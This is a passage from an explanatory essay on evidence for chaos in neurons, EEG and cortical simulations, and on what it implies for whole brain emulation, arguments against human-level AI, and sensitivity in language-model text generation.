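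Freeman's recordings don't seem to establish that the background activity was chaotic and not just noisy. His electrodes picked up the summed activity of many neurons, and the case for chaos relied partly on methods that can give the same result for noise as for chaos. A noisy network that a familiar smell drives into a rhythm would produce much the same recordings. Freeman later moved away from the textbook picture too, and in 2000 proposed the name "stochastic chaos" for brain activity because a brain is noisy, changes over time and constantly receives input. The change from irregular to more orderly activity is better supported than the claim that the irregular activity was deterministic.

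### EEG and filtered noise

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up the activity of millions of neurons. In the mid-1980s, Agnessa Babloyantz and co-workers estimated that the EEG came from an attractor of four or five dimensions during deep sleep, and of about two during one kind of epileptic seizure. If they were right, a handful of variables could describe the activity of a sleeping brain.

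The method turns a single voltage trace into a cloud of points. The voltages at times t, t + τ, t + 2τ and so on, for some fixed delay τ, are the coordinates of one point, and repeating this for each time t in the recording gives the others. The analyst then counts the pairs of points that lie within a distance r of each other. If the count grows in proportion to r^D for small r, D is an estimate of the attractor's dimension. As the analyst adds coordinates, D levels off for a low-dimensional attractor but keeps rising for ideal noise, because noise fills whatever space is available.

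But it can also level off for noise that varies slowly. Successive voltages are then nearly equal, so many pairs of points are close together only because they come from neighbouring moments. The cloud looks like a thin thread, which has a low dimension. EEG signals do vary slowly, partly because the skull and the recording equipment filter out fast changes. In 1993, Paul Rapp and colleagues showed that filtered noise can mimic a low-dimensional chaotic attractor.

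In 1992, James Theiler and colleagues proposed a check called the surrogate-data test. The analyst splits the recording into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The result, called a surrogate, has the same mix of frequencies as the original, but the shifts destroy any nonlinear structure. If the original's estimated dimension is no lower than that of many such surrogates, the estimate is not evidence of chaos.

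In 2001, Ralph Andrzejak and colleagues applied an improved version of this test to several kinds of brain recording. They could not distinguish the scalp EEG of healthy volunteers with open eyes from filtered noise. Recordings of seizures from inside the skull showed the strongest signs of nonlinear deterministic dynamics, and the other recordings fell in between. The healthy brain could still be chaotic. AI Impacts points out that any chaos in a normal EEG must have many dimensions, which makes it very difficult to reconstruct from a few electrodes.

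Seizures give clearer evidence because huge numbers of neurons fire together, producing large, repetitive waves that a few variables can describe. AI Impacts calls seizure activity "clearly chaotic", with errors that double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear dynamics looks sound, but the evidence for chaos is weaker. Failing the surrogate test rules out only simple filtered noise, and a regular cycle with some noise added would also fail it. In 1996 Hernández, Valdés and Vila modelled one common seizure pattern as a noisy cycle of this kind. AI Impacts also reports that the Lyapunov exponent falls minutes before a seizure and so helps to predict it, but in 2003 Ying-Cheng Lai and colleagues argued that exponents estimated from EEG had no such predictive power.

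### One extra spike in a rat's cortex

An experimenter who disturbs the brain knows exactly what changed, so does not have to infer everything from an irregular signal. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated that a single extra spike in a rat's barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, leads to about 28 more spikes, give or take 13. They calculated this figure rather than counting the extra spikes directly.

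The researchers first estimated the chance that one extra input makes a neuron fire. In 40 neurons of young, anaesthetised rats, they injected small pulses of current shaped like the input from another neuron. The effect was visible only when they averaged across trials. Across the cells, the chance of an extra spike within 5 milliseconds rose by 0.061 for each picocoulomb of charge. Earlier recordings from connected pairs of neurons put the charge of a real input at about 0.31 picocoulombs, so the chance per input is 0.061 × 0.31, or about 0.019. Each neuron connects to roughly 1,500 others, so one extra spike would cause about 28 extra spikes among them (1,500 × 0.019).

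London and colleagues then tested the calculation. About 4 per cent of neuron pairs in this area are connected, so an extra spike should raise an average neighbour's chance of firing by 0.019 × 0.04, or 0.00076. Over 10 to 20 milliseconds, that is an extra 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. They stimulated ten neurons 13,000 times in all while an array of electrodes recorded the neighbours, and found an increase of 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second, a close match for such a small effect.

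If every extra spike caused 28 more, there would be 17 million after five steps. In practice, the growth soon stops because some of the new spikes occur in inhibitory neurons, which prevent other spikes. Extra and missing spikes then appear at the same rate, so overall activity is almost back to normal, but the detailed pattern of spikes is different.

The inference about timing depends on how much each neuron's voltage still differs at that stage between the disturbed and undisturbed cases, which London and colleagues estimated at 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. To fire at a reliable time despite this difference, a neuron needs an input that quickly raises its voltage by about twice as much. In recordings from nine cells, rises fast enough for one-millisecond precision occurred about once every three hours per neuron, and rises fast enough for five-millisecond precision occurred less than once every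 100 seconds. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex relies mostly on average firing rates over many neurons, because a message carried by exact spike times would rarely survive.

The large effect of each spike suggests that single spikes carry little information. The network's activity is bounded, so if differences grow in some directions, they must shrink in others, and the network soon loses any trace of which spike caused the change.

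London and colleagues' argument about rate coding has several limits. The rats were under anaesthesia, which may make fast voltage rises rarer, and the calculation assumes that a neuron simply adds up its inputs. London and colleagues also don't apply the argument to responses to rapidly changing stimuli, where other researchers had already found millisecond precision. Brette notes that most theories of spike timing depend on when neurons fire relative to one another, so variation relative to the stimulus does not refute them. But an extra spike would disturb relative timing too, so London and colleagues' case is stronger than one based on variability alone.

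Their experiment does not strictly establish chaos either. A whole spike is a large disturbance by the standards of chaos theory, so the rat data could also fit a network like Monteforte and Wolf's, which was sensitive to a single spike but not chaotic.

### A simulated piece of cortex, run twice

A simulation can be rerun from an identical state. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a model of a small block of touch-processing cortex from a two-week-old rat, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Each neuron has a realistic shape and set of ion channels. The main source of noise is the synapses, which release their chemical transmitter at random. In a living brain, a spike arriving at a synapse may cause release only about 10 per cent of the time.

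The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed between the two runs by, on average, more than half as much as they would between unrelated runs. Small traces of the shared starting point lasted for up to 400 milliseconds. In a simulation of a block seven times larger, the voltages of the original block's neurons diverged at almost the same speed, much as the largest Lyapunov exponent of a random network levels off as the network grows.

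Different random numbers would make any noisy system diverge, so Nolte and colleagues separated noise from chaos in two further experiments:

- They fixed the random numbers, so that the model became deterministic, and added one spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. So did runs that differed only by a tiny pulse of current, which moved most of the affected spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds.
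- They cut the feedback by giving each neuron a recording of its earlier inputs, so that a change in one neuron could not affect the others. An extra spike then had only a brief effect. Random release still made the voltages vary, but less than in the connected network.

They concluded that the noise starts the differences and the network amplifies them. This is the clearest demonstration of sensitive dependence in anything close to real cortex, although they did not calculate a Lyapunov exponent. The result depends on the accuracy of the model, which leaves out several features of real tissue, such as most ion-channel noise and the direct electrical connections between neurons. Additional noise would have to move the voltages by about a millivolt to speed up the divergence.

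*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) extends the single-spike test to 3.5 million much simpler neurons spread across many areas. One added spike in the visual cortex changed firing in every area in less than 50 milliseconds. The test counts an area as changed as soon as it has one extra or missing spike, so it measures how fast a disturbance spreads, not how large it becomes.

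### Reliable responses in a chaotic circuit

Nolte and colleagues then gave their model an input from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. They used spike trains that other researchers had recorded in rats during whisker movements, and repeated the same trains on every run. This input is weak, making up 7 per cent of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 of the cortex, its main target, and less in the deeper layers. Yet it made some neurons fire at almost the same times on every run, despite the random synapses.

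The model was still chaotic during the stimulus. When the researchers restarted it from one saved state in the middle of the stimulus, the two runs separated about as fast as before. But they separated only as far as any two responses to that stimulus, which were already fairly similar. Much of that similarity depended on the same feedback that amplifies noise. When the researchers cut the feedback, the thalamic input produced a much weaker response, and only the neurons near its synapses became more reliable. As in the simpler networks, input can limit how far runs drift apart without making the network stable.

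Spikes can also be precisely timed in active animals. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes fell in brief windows just after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little as is theoretically possible. So the claim that cortical spike timing is unreliable holds at most for some kinds of activity. It seems to fit spontaneous activity and responses to slowly changing stimuli, but not the first response to a touch.

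In the newest perturbation experiment, *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice. They usually added between one and seven spikes and watched 100 to 300 neighbouring neurons through a microscope. Across 54 stimulated neurons, about 15 per cent of the neighbours fired significantly more within 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. Only 5 to 8 per cent of nearby neurons are directly connected, so much of the effect must have travelled through intermediate cells. Earlier studies had found that a neuron's spike influences fewer than 1 per cent of its neighbours and mainly inhibits them. It is not clear why the results differ so much.

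In some sessions, Ribeiro and colleagues stimulated up to ten neurons in turn and trained a classifier to identify the stimulated neuron from its neighbours' activity. The classifier was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 25 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy fell quickly once the stimulation ended. This fits the view of London and colleagues that the network soon loses information about where a disturbance began.

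The disturbance may have persisted even after its average effect faded. Averaging over 100 or more trials keeps only the part of the effect that is the same each time. If an extra spike changes the network's later activity differently on every trial, the differences cancel in the average, even if each change is permanent. The experiment shows that the cortex is sensitive to an extra spike, but it cannot show whether nearby trajectories diverge.

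Small disturbances can also affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* (2013) cites experiments by Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht in which rodents detected the stimulation of a single neuron in the barrel cortex. The neuron fired a rapid train of spikes, however, rather than a single spike. The animals could detect the train only if some of its effect was consistent, so this too is evidence of sensitivity and not of chaos.

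### Is the brain near a critical point?

Many researchers think the cortex fits the critical-brain hypothesis, which *Network structure influences self-organized criticality in neural networks with dynamical synapses* (2025) describes as the idea that neural networks work near a critical point between ordered and disordered phases. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues use, the branching parameter σ is the average number of further spikes that one spike leads to. A burst of activity dies out if σ is well below 1 and can sustain itself if σ is above 1. Near 1, bursts of all sizes occur, from a few neurons to most of the network. Theorists expect a network with σ near 1 to respond to the widest range of inputs and to process information well.

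The main evidence is that the sizes of neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of activity, follow a power law. Small avalanches are common, large ones are rare, and no size is typical. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (2025) reviews these observations in slices of rat cortex, in living rats and monkeys, and in electrical and magnetic recordings of the human brain. Avalanches depart from the usual pattern in some people with epilepsy or schizophrenia.

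But power laws are weak evidence, because several processes unrelated to criticality also produce them, as *Symmetry breaking and avalanche shapes in modular neural networks* (2026) points out. A stricter test is whether the power laws for avalanche size, duration and shape fit together as they should at a critical point. *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics* (2025) calls this a fairly reliable measure of how close a system is to criticality.

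Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the average size of an avalanche in their mice grew with the square of its duration, as theory predicts, for avalanches of up to 0.7 seconds. The neighbours' response to stimulation grew in proportion to the number of added spikes raised to the power of about 0.28, so doubling the spikes increased the response by only about a fifth. A simulated network of 90,000 neurons gave nearly the same exponent when σ was close to 1. In a comment on the work, *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) note that Ribeiro and colleagues tuned the model to reproduce these exponents, and that nobody yet knows why spontaneous spikes follow a different exponent from induced ones. The model also has no inhibitory neurons, which is a large omission for a theory of cortex.

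Even if the hypothesis is right, the brain may or may not be chaotic. The critical point in σ is where activity begins to sustain itself instead of dying out, while the edge of chaos is where differences begin to grow instead of dying out, and a network can be past one boundary but not the other. The model cortex of Nolte and colleagues is normally just below the critical point, yet its runs diverged, and they did so at about the same speed when the researchers pushed the model above that point. A σ near 1 is also consistent with the 28 extra spikes in rats, because σ is a net figure and the 28 is counted without subtracting the spikes that inhibition then removes.

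### Does the cortex suppress its own chaos?

In *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, Borjkhani, Sharif and Borjkhani (2026) suggest that the visual cortex is prone to chaos but that its feedback controls the chaos. The three variables in their model are excitatory activity (E), inhibitory activity (I) and background drive (M).

dE/dt = −E(1 − I²) + k_E·S

dI/dt = −I(aI² − M²) + k_I·E

dM/dt = M(b − E² − I²) − γ(M − M₀)

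S is the visual stimulus. Without the last term in each line, the equations are a very simple example of chaos, well known to mathematicians. The largest Lyapunov exponent is then 0.069 at a = 0.4 and b = 2, and the system is chaotic for about 87 per cent of the values of a and b that the researchers tried. The last terms let excitation recruit inhibition, and they pull the background drive back to a normal level, M₀. With k_I = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, the system follows a regular cycle instead of a chaotic path, and the variance of E falls by 93 per cent.

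This shows that two simple kinds of feedback can remove chaos from a small system, but it gives little evidence about whether they do so in a brain. The starting equations come from ecology, and Borjkhani and colleagues say they did not derive them from the biology of synapses. They chose the system because it was chaotic. The chaos also depends on the factor (1 − I²), which makes strong inhibition increase excitation. When they tried two alternatives without this feature, the chaos disappeared.

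The spiking is not very lifelike either. When the chaotic version of the model drove a simulated neuron, the neuron's spikes had an irregularity of 0.27, on a scale where perfectly regular firing scores 0 and neurons in living cortex score 0.7 to 1.0. A regular cycle would presumably score even lower. Borjkhani and colleagues also cite work on a different model in which slow regulation of this kind creates chaos instead of removing it.

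### Telling chaos from noise in a living brain

Brette writes that a neuron may respond differently to the same stimulus on two occasions because of randomness, chaos, or dependence on something the experimenter did not control, such as attention. Researchers can predict much of the variation in a cortical neuron's response from the activity of its neighbours on the same trial, so a good deal of what looks like noise in one cell reflects the state of the surrounding network. That state may itself be random, chaotic or meaningful to the animal.

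A longer recording helps less than one might expect, because methods for detecting chaos need a signal whose statistics stay the same, and a brain learns, tires and changes its level of arousal during the recording. Electrodes and microscopes also sample only a small fraction of the neurons, and the activity of the rest looks like noise to the experimenter. Nolte and colleagues switched off the random release of transmitter in their model to see whether the divergence continued without it, but no one can do this in a living animal.

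The evidence for chaos is therefore stronger in some parts of the nervous system than in others. A few cells and small circuits probably are chaotic under some conditions. Recordings from the olfactory bulb and the scalp are inconclusive. In the cortex, one spike measurably affects the surrounding network, and in the most detailed simulation such small differences grow until the runs have little in common. However, nobody has measured a positive Lyapunov exponent in living cortex. Forecasts of individual spikes in a living brain would fail within a fraction of a second whether the main cause was chaos or noise. The distinction matters much more for a digital copy of a brain, because its operators could control the noise.

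## Would a machine copy of a brain be unpredictable?

Whole brain emulations are the AI systems most likely to inherit chaos from brains, because they are meant to copy a particular brain's dynamics. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, argue that an emulation of a chaotic brain would diverge from the original almost immediately. They are probably right, but divergence is a poor test of how good a copy is, because the original brain would also diverge from its own earlier path if someone could restart it. In some ways a digital copy would be easier to predict than the person.

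### Chaos at every scale

The argument starts with the random thermal motion of molecules, which nobody can measure in full. AI Impacts points out that anyone who could would be able to break the second law of thermodynamics, by opening a tiny gate only for fast molecules to make one container hotter than another without doing any work. Any copy of a brain therefore starts with small errors. If these errors change how a protein behaves, the protein changes when a neuron fires, and the neuron changes the activity of a network, then the errors grow until they affect what the person does.

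A practical emulation has to be coarse-grained, replacing fine detail with averages. If there is chaos at every scale, the details it leaves out will eventually matter. Heninger and Johnson conclude that neither a simulation of every neuron nor the most accurate copy that physics allows could follow a particular brain for more than a second.

The one-second figure seems to come from the Lyapunov time, which they put at typically less than a second for chaos in neurons. But the prediction horizon also depends on the starting error. If the copy is accurate to one part in a million, the horizon is about 14 Lyapunov times. That is 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the guinea pig's inferior olive and, using AI Impacts' doubling times, 6 to 10 seconds for a human seizure. So one second is a fair order of magnitude for the activity of neurons, but it doesn't measure how long the copy and the person would go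 on making the same decisions.

Heninger and Johnson also qualify the argument. They suggest three reasons why people are often predictable. The relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time. The chaos may have stable statistics. And people predict one another with brains of similar structure, which may work better than a model built differently. They also admit that an unbroken chain of chaos from atoms to behaviour is hard to demonstrate, because most scales can be either chaotic or regular. They think such a chain is likely only for some parts of the brain in some circumstances.

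### Does some scale average out the detail below it?

Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, argues that emulation requires scale separation, meaning that the brain has a level at which finer interactions average out. Without such a level, a model that leaves out everything below some size could not work.

Software that emulates an old game console on a PC has to reproduce the console's operations on bits, but not its circuits or the quality of its silicon, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5*. This is possible because the console's designers built its circuits to treat any voltage within a certain range as a 1 and restore it to the proper level at each step, which erases small errors completely. A neuron similarly either fires or doesn't, but the timing of its spike can vary continuously.

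According to AI Impacts, one non-chaotic scale in the middle would keep molecular noise from affecting behaviour, because the averages at that scale would be predictable. This seems too optimistic, because averaging reduces noise without removing it. The average over a billion independent molecules still varies by about one part in 30,000, and a chaotic network at the scale above would amplify that variation to full size in only about ten Lyapunov times. So even a brain with a non-chaotic middle scale could quickly diverge from its copy.

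Sandberg's condition is easier to meet if the emulation only has to behave as the person might have behaved. The finer detail can then affect the trajectory, as long as it acts like random noise. The modellers could replace that detail with random numbers that have the same statistics. Each run would differ, but the probability of each kind of behaviour would stay the same. Nolte and colleagues did this in their model of rat cortex, which released transmitter at random and still responded reliably to touch.

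The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends enormously on the level of detail. In the estimates that AI Impacts collects, a model at the level of neurons and synapses needs between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second. Modelling proteins and the fine structure of neurons takes about 10²¹, and following the random motion of molecules takes 10⁴³, which is far beyond any foreseeable computer. If random numbers can stand in for the molecules, the simulation doesn't need to follow their motion.

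Some molecular states could last for years and store part of a memory, in which case a scan of the brain would have to record them. Heninger and Johnson find it plausible that no classical model captures everything in the brain that matters for behaviour, although they say practically all neuroscientists disagree. They know of no evidence that the human brain amplifies quantum effects. If it does but uses them only as a source of randomness, an ordinary random number generator should work just as well in the copy.

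### One extra spike in a model of the whole cortex

The best-known demonstration of sensitivity in a simulated brain comes from Izhikevich and Edelman's *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (2008). Their model covered the whole cortex and the thalamus, with a million neurons of 22 types and almost half a billion synapses. They took the long-range wiring from scans of a human brain, the local wiring from the visual cortex of cats, and the firing patterns from rat neurons.

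At first the activity died out within seconds. To prevent this, they made the synapses release small amounts of transmitter at random for half an hour of model time, while the connections changed with experience. The network could then sustain its own activity, so they switched off the random release, ran the model for another half hour without any noise, and saved its state.

They then ran the model twice from the saved state, and in one run they added a single spike to one neuron in the frontal cortex. The total electrical activity looked alike at first, but such runs differed by one standard deviation after an average of only 400 milliseconds. Eventually the extra spike changed the activity of every neuron. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the neuron's location and type made no significant difference.

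When Izhikevich and Edelman added the effect of one input to one neuron, instead of a whole spike, the runs took longer to diverge, and often nothing changed. This leaves open whether the model was chaotic in the strict sense or, like the inhibitory network of Monteforte and Wolf, stable against very small errors and unstable against larger ones. The model also received no sensory input, and in other simulations such input limits how far runs drift apart. Divergence was faster in larger versions of the network, whereas Nolte and colleagues found that size had almost no effect in their more detailed model.

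The experiments on rats suggest that real brains are sensitive too, so the model's extreme sensitivity may not be a shortcoming, though *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a review of the field, lists it as one. Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure whether single spikes are too volatile to matter and only statistical patterns do, or whether every spike helps shape what the brain does at a given moment. Both can be true, since one spike might determine which of several typical things a person does next without changing which things are typical.

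### What a good copy has to match

If Heninger and Johnson are right about chaos, a living brain restored to its state of a minute ago, as exactly as physics allows, would soon diverge from its earlier run. Tiny errors in the restored state and new molecular noise would make it diverge about as quickly as an emulation would. It would still plainly be the same person's brain, so a good copy doesn't have to match one particular trajectory.

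A more sensible standard is that the copy has the same dispositions as the original, meaning the same probabilities of doing various things in a given situation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom take roughly this view in their 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute. They allow an emulation to differ from the original because of noise or chaos, provided that it behaves as one would expect the original to under the same noise.

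Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs and, given everything about her, has a 70 per cent chance of taking the first. A perfect copy of her has the same chance, but the two will make the same choice only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A friend who guesses that she'll take the first job will be right 70 per cent of the time.

AI Impacts also claims that rules of thumb about people might predict them better than a simulation of all their neurons, just as historical averages predict the weather better than detailed forecasts do beyond the forecasts' horizon. The example shows that this is right for a single run of the copy. But someone who ran the copy a thousand times would discover the 70 per cent and could then predict as well as the friend. They could also do this in situations the friend had never seen.

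The standard is hard to test because the original can face each choice only once, so researchers would have to compare the original and the copy over many choices. If the copy meets the standard, the original should take about 70 per cent of the options that the copy takes in 70 per cent of its runs.

Dispositions can also drift apart. If the woman takes one job and her copy takes the other, they will have different experiences and may be rather different people a year later. Heninger and Johnson also raise the possibility, without making a strong claim, that the statistics of a brain's behaviour might themselves change chaotically. If this happened quickly, repeated runs of the copy would soon become a poor guide to the person. We can't tell from the evidence on chaos in single spikes whether it happens.

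### Saving and rerunning a digital mind

Operators can save the state of a digital emulation and rerun it exactly, as they can with any digital network. This works even if the emulation includes simulated noise, because computers normally generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, called the seed. Operators can reuse the seed to repeat the noise, or change it to sample something else the emulation might have done. Izhikevich and Edelman could trace the divergence between two runs of their model to one spike only because the runs were otherwise identical.

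Operators could use this to look ahead by running a copy of the emulation and seeing what it does before they let the original act. They would not have to understand how it works. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, notes that even the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a very simple rule, has to be run before anyone can see what it will do. Operators can at least always run a digital system to find out.

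The preview is exact only if the operators know the inputs. Suppose an emulation negotiates by email. When a message arrives, the operators can give it to a copy of the emulation, read the reply and decide whether to send it. The emulation can't behave well in the preview and badly afterwards, because it does the same thing when given the same input. But the operators can't preview the tenth reply this way, because it depends on what the other side writes in the meantime. If the emulation is chaotic, even a good guess at those messages isn't enough, because one different word could lead to a different answer. Beyond the next exchange, the operators can only sample many possible conversations.

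An emulation with eyes and ears would be harder to preview, because new input would arrive constantly and a copy used for previewing would have to run faster than real time. Izhikevich and Edelman's computers took a minute to calculate one second of activity. Still, operators who recorded the inputs could replay an incident exactly, then change one thing at a time to find the cause, which nobody can do with a human employee.

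### Why analogue chips lose this advantage

A machine copy of a brain can be rerun exactly only on digital hardware. Simon describes analogue computers as devices that store information in continuous physical quantities and compute by measuring them. Some brain-inspired chips work this way. In Heidelberg's BrainScaleS system, for example, the voltage in a physical circuit represents the voltage of a neuron. Other brain-inspired chips, such as Intel's Loihi, are digital.

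The operators of an analogue chip cannot read its state exactly. If they record each voltage to one part in a thousand and the network has a Lyapunov time of 10 milliseconds, a rerun from the recording will follow the first run for only about 70 milliseconds. Recording to one part in a million extends this to about 140 milliseconds. Even a rerun from a perfect recording would soon diverge, because heat keeps disturbing the voltages and the circuits have no fixed levels to restore them to.

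No two analogue circuits are quite identical, so a network moved to another chip would follow slightly different rules. This could change the network's dispositions as well as its trajectory, so safety tests on one chip would not fully carry over to the next. Operators could still test each chip many times and measure how often it fails. If the network isn't chaotic, its errors would stay small and reruns would nearly agree. But operators running a chaotic network on analogue hardware would be in much the same position as neuroscientists studying a living brain, except that they could measure and reset far more of it.

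### Worms, flies and mice

Brain emulation is not yet advanced enough for chaos to be the main obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which draws mostly on a 2025 report on the state of the field, divides the task into scanning and functionalisation. Scanning identifies which neurons in a particular brain connect to which, and how strongly. Functionalisation is working out how those neurons and connections behave.

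The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2023, AI Impacts reported that nobody had made a simulation that behaves like the worm. It attributed this partly to a lack of funding, but also took it as a sign that emulation is harder than people had thought. A map of connections leaves out most of what a modeller needs to know, including how strong each connection is and how each neuron responds to its inputs, so the failure isn't evidence that the worm is chaotic.

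Scanning has since advanced faster than functionalisation. In 2024, a large consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding, although they gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties. The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 200,000 cells, while a whole mouse brain has around 70 million neurons. None of these projects has produced a copy of one particular animal that behaves as that animal did. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task" that would require neuroscience to work on an industrial scale.

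### Is the brain beyond mathematics?

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a much stronger claim than AI Impacts does. They argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and that this will never change. Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Barry Smith a philosopher. Their argument has four steps:

1. The only way to build an AI with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
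2. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain is a complex system.

In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) associate seven properties with complex systems. Chaos is one of them, but perhaps not the most important, and they concentrate on three others. First, the variables needed to describe a complex system change over time, as when a child learns to swim. Second, the system's parts behave differently in different surroundings. Third, the system is non-ergodic, by which they mean that no amount of observation reveals stable laws or statistics. Their example is children in a playground, whose games can change at any time for any number of reasons. If brains were like this in every respect, statistical prediction would fail along with exact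 prediction, and a model could not match even a person's dispositions.

Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion would not support the pessimistic argument about AI safety, because if they are right, nobody will ever build a machine that inherits the brain's complexity. They also describe trained networks as deterministic once they are in use, and put them among the "logic systems", whose behaviour people can model and predict. This overstates how predictable deterministic systems are, since a computer can run the logistic map at r = 4, which is both deterministic and chaotic.

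Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument. Simon thinks it confuses two meanings of emulation. A forecaster can't say which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but can simulate one that behaves like a real hurricane. Similarly, a program might fail to reproduce a particular person's choices and still have human-level intelligence. Simon compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that musicians used to make music even though it couldn't capture all the small irregularities of a human drummer.

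Landgrebe and Smith's notion of mathematical impossibility is also too weak to support their conclusion. One of their examples is the motion of several bodies under gravity, which has no general solution in the form of a formula. But Simon points out that NASA has landed a craft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. Its engineers needed only a good enough approximation and corrections along the way.

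Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that today's mathematics cannot model a brain. They come close to conceding this in their 2021 paper, where they allow that suitable methods might appear if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. Rapaport also rejects the idea that AI has to be perfect. A self-driving car has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which doesn't require proof that it will never crash. Saba, in *AI without Fear*, adds that people can build systems they can't model, such as programs that rewrite themselves as they run.

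The most damaging objection is to the first step. Rapaport argues that emulating a brain was never the goal of AI, which only has to produce abilities within the human range by whatever method works. AI developers have since achieved much of this without a model of the brain. In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machines could not learn to hold real conversations from recorded ones, because such data are never representative. Language models trained on human text now hold long conversations on almost any subject. In the same paper, they wrote that nobody can adequately model the surroundings of an agent such as a self-driving car in the dense traffic of downtown San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in that city since 2023.

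In the 2025 second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith maintain that their arguments already apply to language models. They class these models as narrow AI, which can handle only the kind of material in its training data. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that language models now solve research problems nobody had solved before.

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) finds the argument against AI unconvincing but suggests that it might work against AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People often build things they don't understand, and intelligent systems may be too complex for anyone to formally guarantee their safety. This worry is more serious than the original claim because it doesn't depend on AI being impossible. But the difficulty of modelling a brain gives it only limited support, because neuroscientists lack most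 of the brain's parameters, while the developers of a digital system have them all.

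## Are language models chaotic when they write text?

Language models are much easier to test for chaos than living brains, because researchers can run a model twice from almost the same state. In tests so far, a tiny change can lead a model to write a completely different text. But the change usually has no visible effect until the model reaches a point where two words are almost equally likely, which is not how differences grow in an ordinary chaotic system.

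### Text generation as a repeated map

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far, called the context, into a list of numbers known as an embedding. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, and at the end every token in the vocabulary gets a score. The software picks one token, appends it to the context and repeats the process with the longer context:

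new context = old context + chosen token

With greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the ideal map is deterministic. With sampling, it draws the token at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Researchers who look for chaos mostly use greedy decoding because it leaves out the deliberate randomness.

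The logistic map's input can change by any amount, but this map acts on texts, where the smallest possible change is one token. If two contexts are identical, the ideal model continues them identically. Picking a token also discards most of the information in the scores, so a small internal change has no effect on the text unless it changes which token scores highest. The change can still persist inside the model, because the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them at later steps.

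### A small change to the prompt

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) avoided this problem by changing a prompt's embeddings instead of its words. They used a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. One prompt asked for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added random changes to the embeddings, with a total size of about 0.0004, and compared the runs under greedy decoding. Much smaller changes would have been indistinguishable from rounding errors in the model's 16-bit arithmetic, while much larger ones would have altered the first token.

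In about 90 per cent of the pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first. The change remained in the model's internal numbers, but the distance between the runs could even shrink. Once the runs produced different tokens, they separated abruptly, until they were about as far apart as two runs can get. The other 10 per cent followed less regular patterns.

Exponential curves fitted these distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues could not give a reliable Lyapunov exponent. Instead, they measured the number of tokens before the two runs first produce different tokens. They called this the first-divergence time and treated it as a counterpart of the Lyapunov time. They also compared the runs sentence by sentence, using a separate model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. The separation then looked more gradual, but averaging over the many tokens in a sentence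 would smooth out a sudden jump.

### Which parts of the model stretch differences

Jaca and colleagues calculated the matrix of slopes, or Jacobian, for each part of the model's 28 layers to find where the sensitivity comes from.

Attention is the part of the model that combines information from different places in the text. At each position, it takes a weighted average of values from that position and earlier ones, with weights computed from the model's current state. Averaging by itself cannot enlarge a difference. But a small difference also changes the weights, and the difference can grow as the model draws on other parts of the text. Attention could enlarge differences in every layer, and its maximum effect grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

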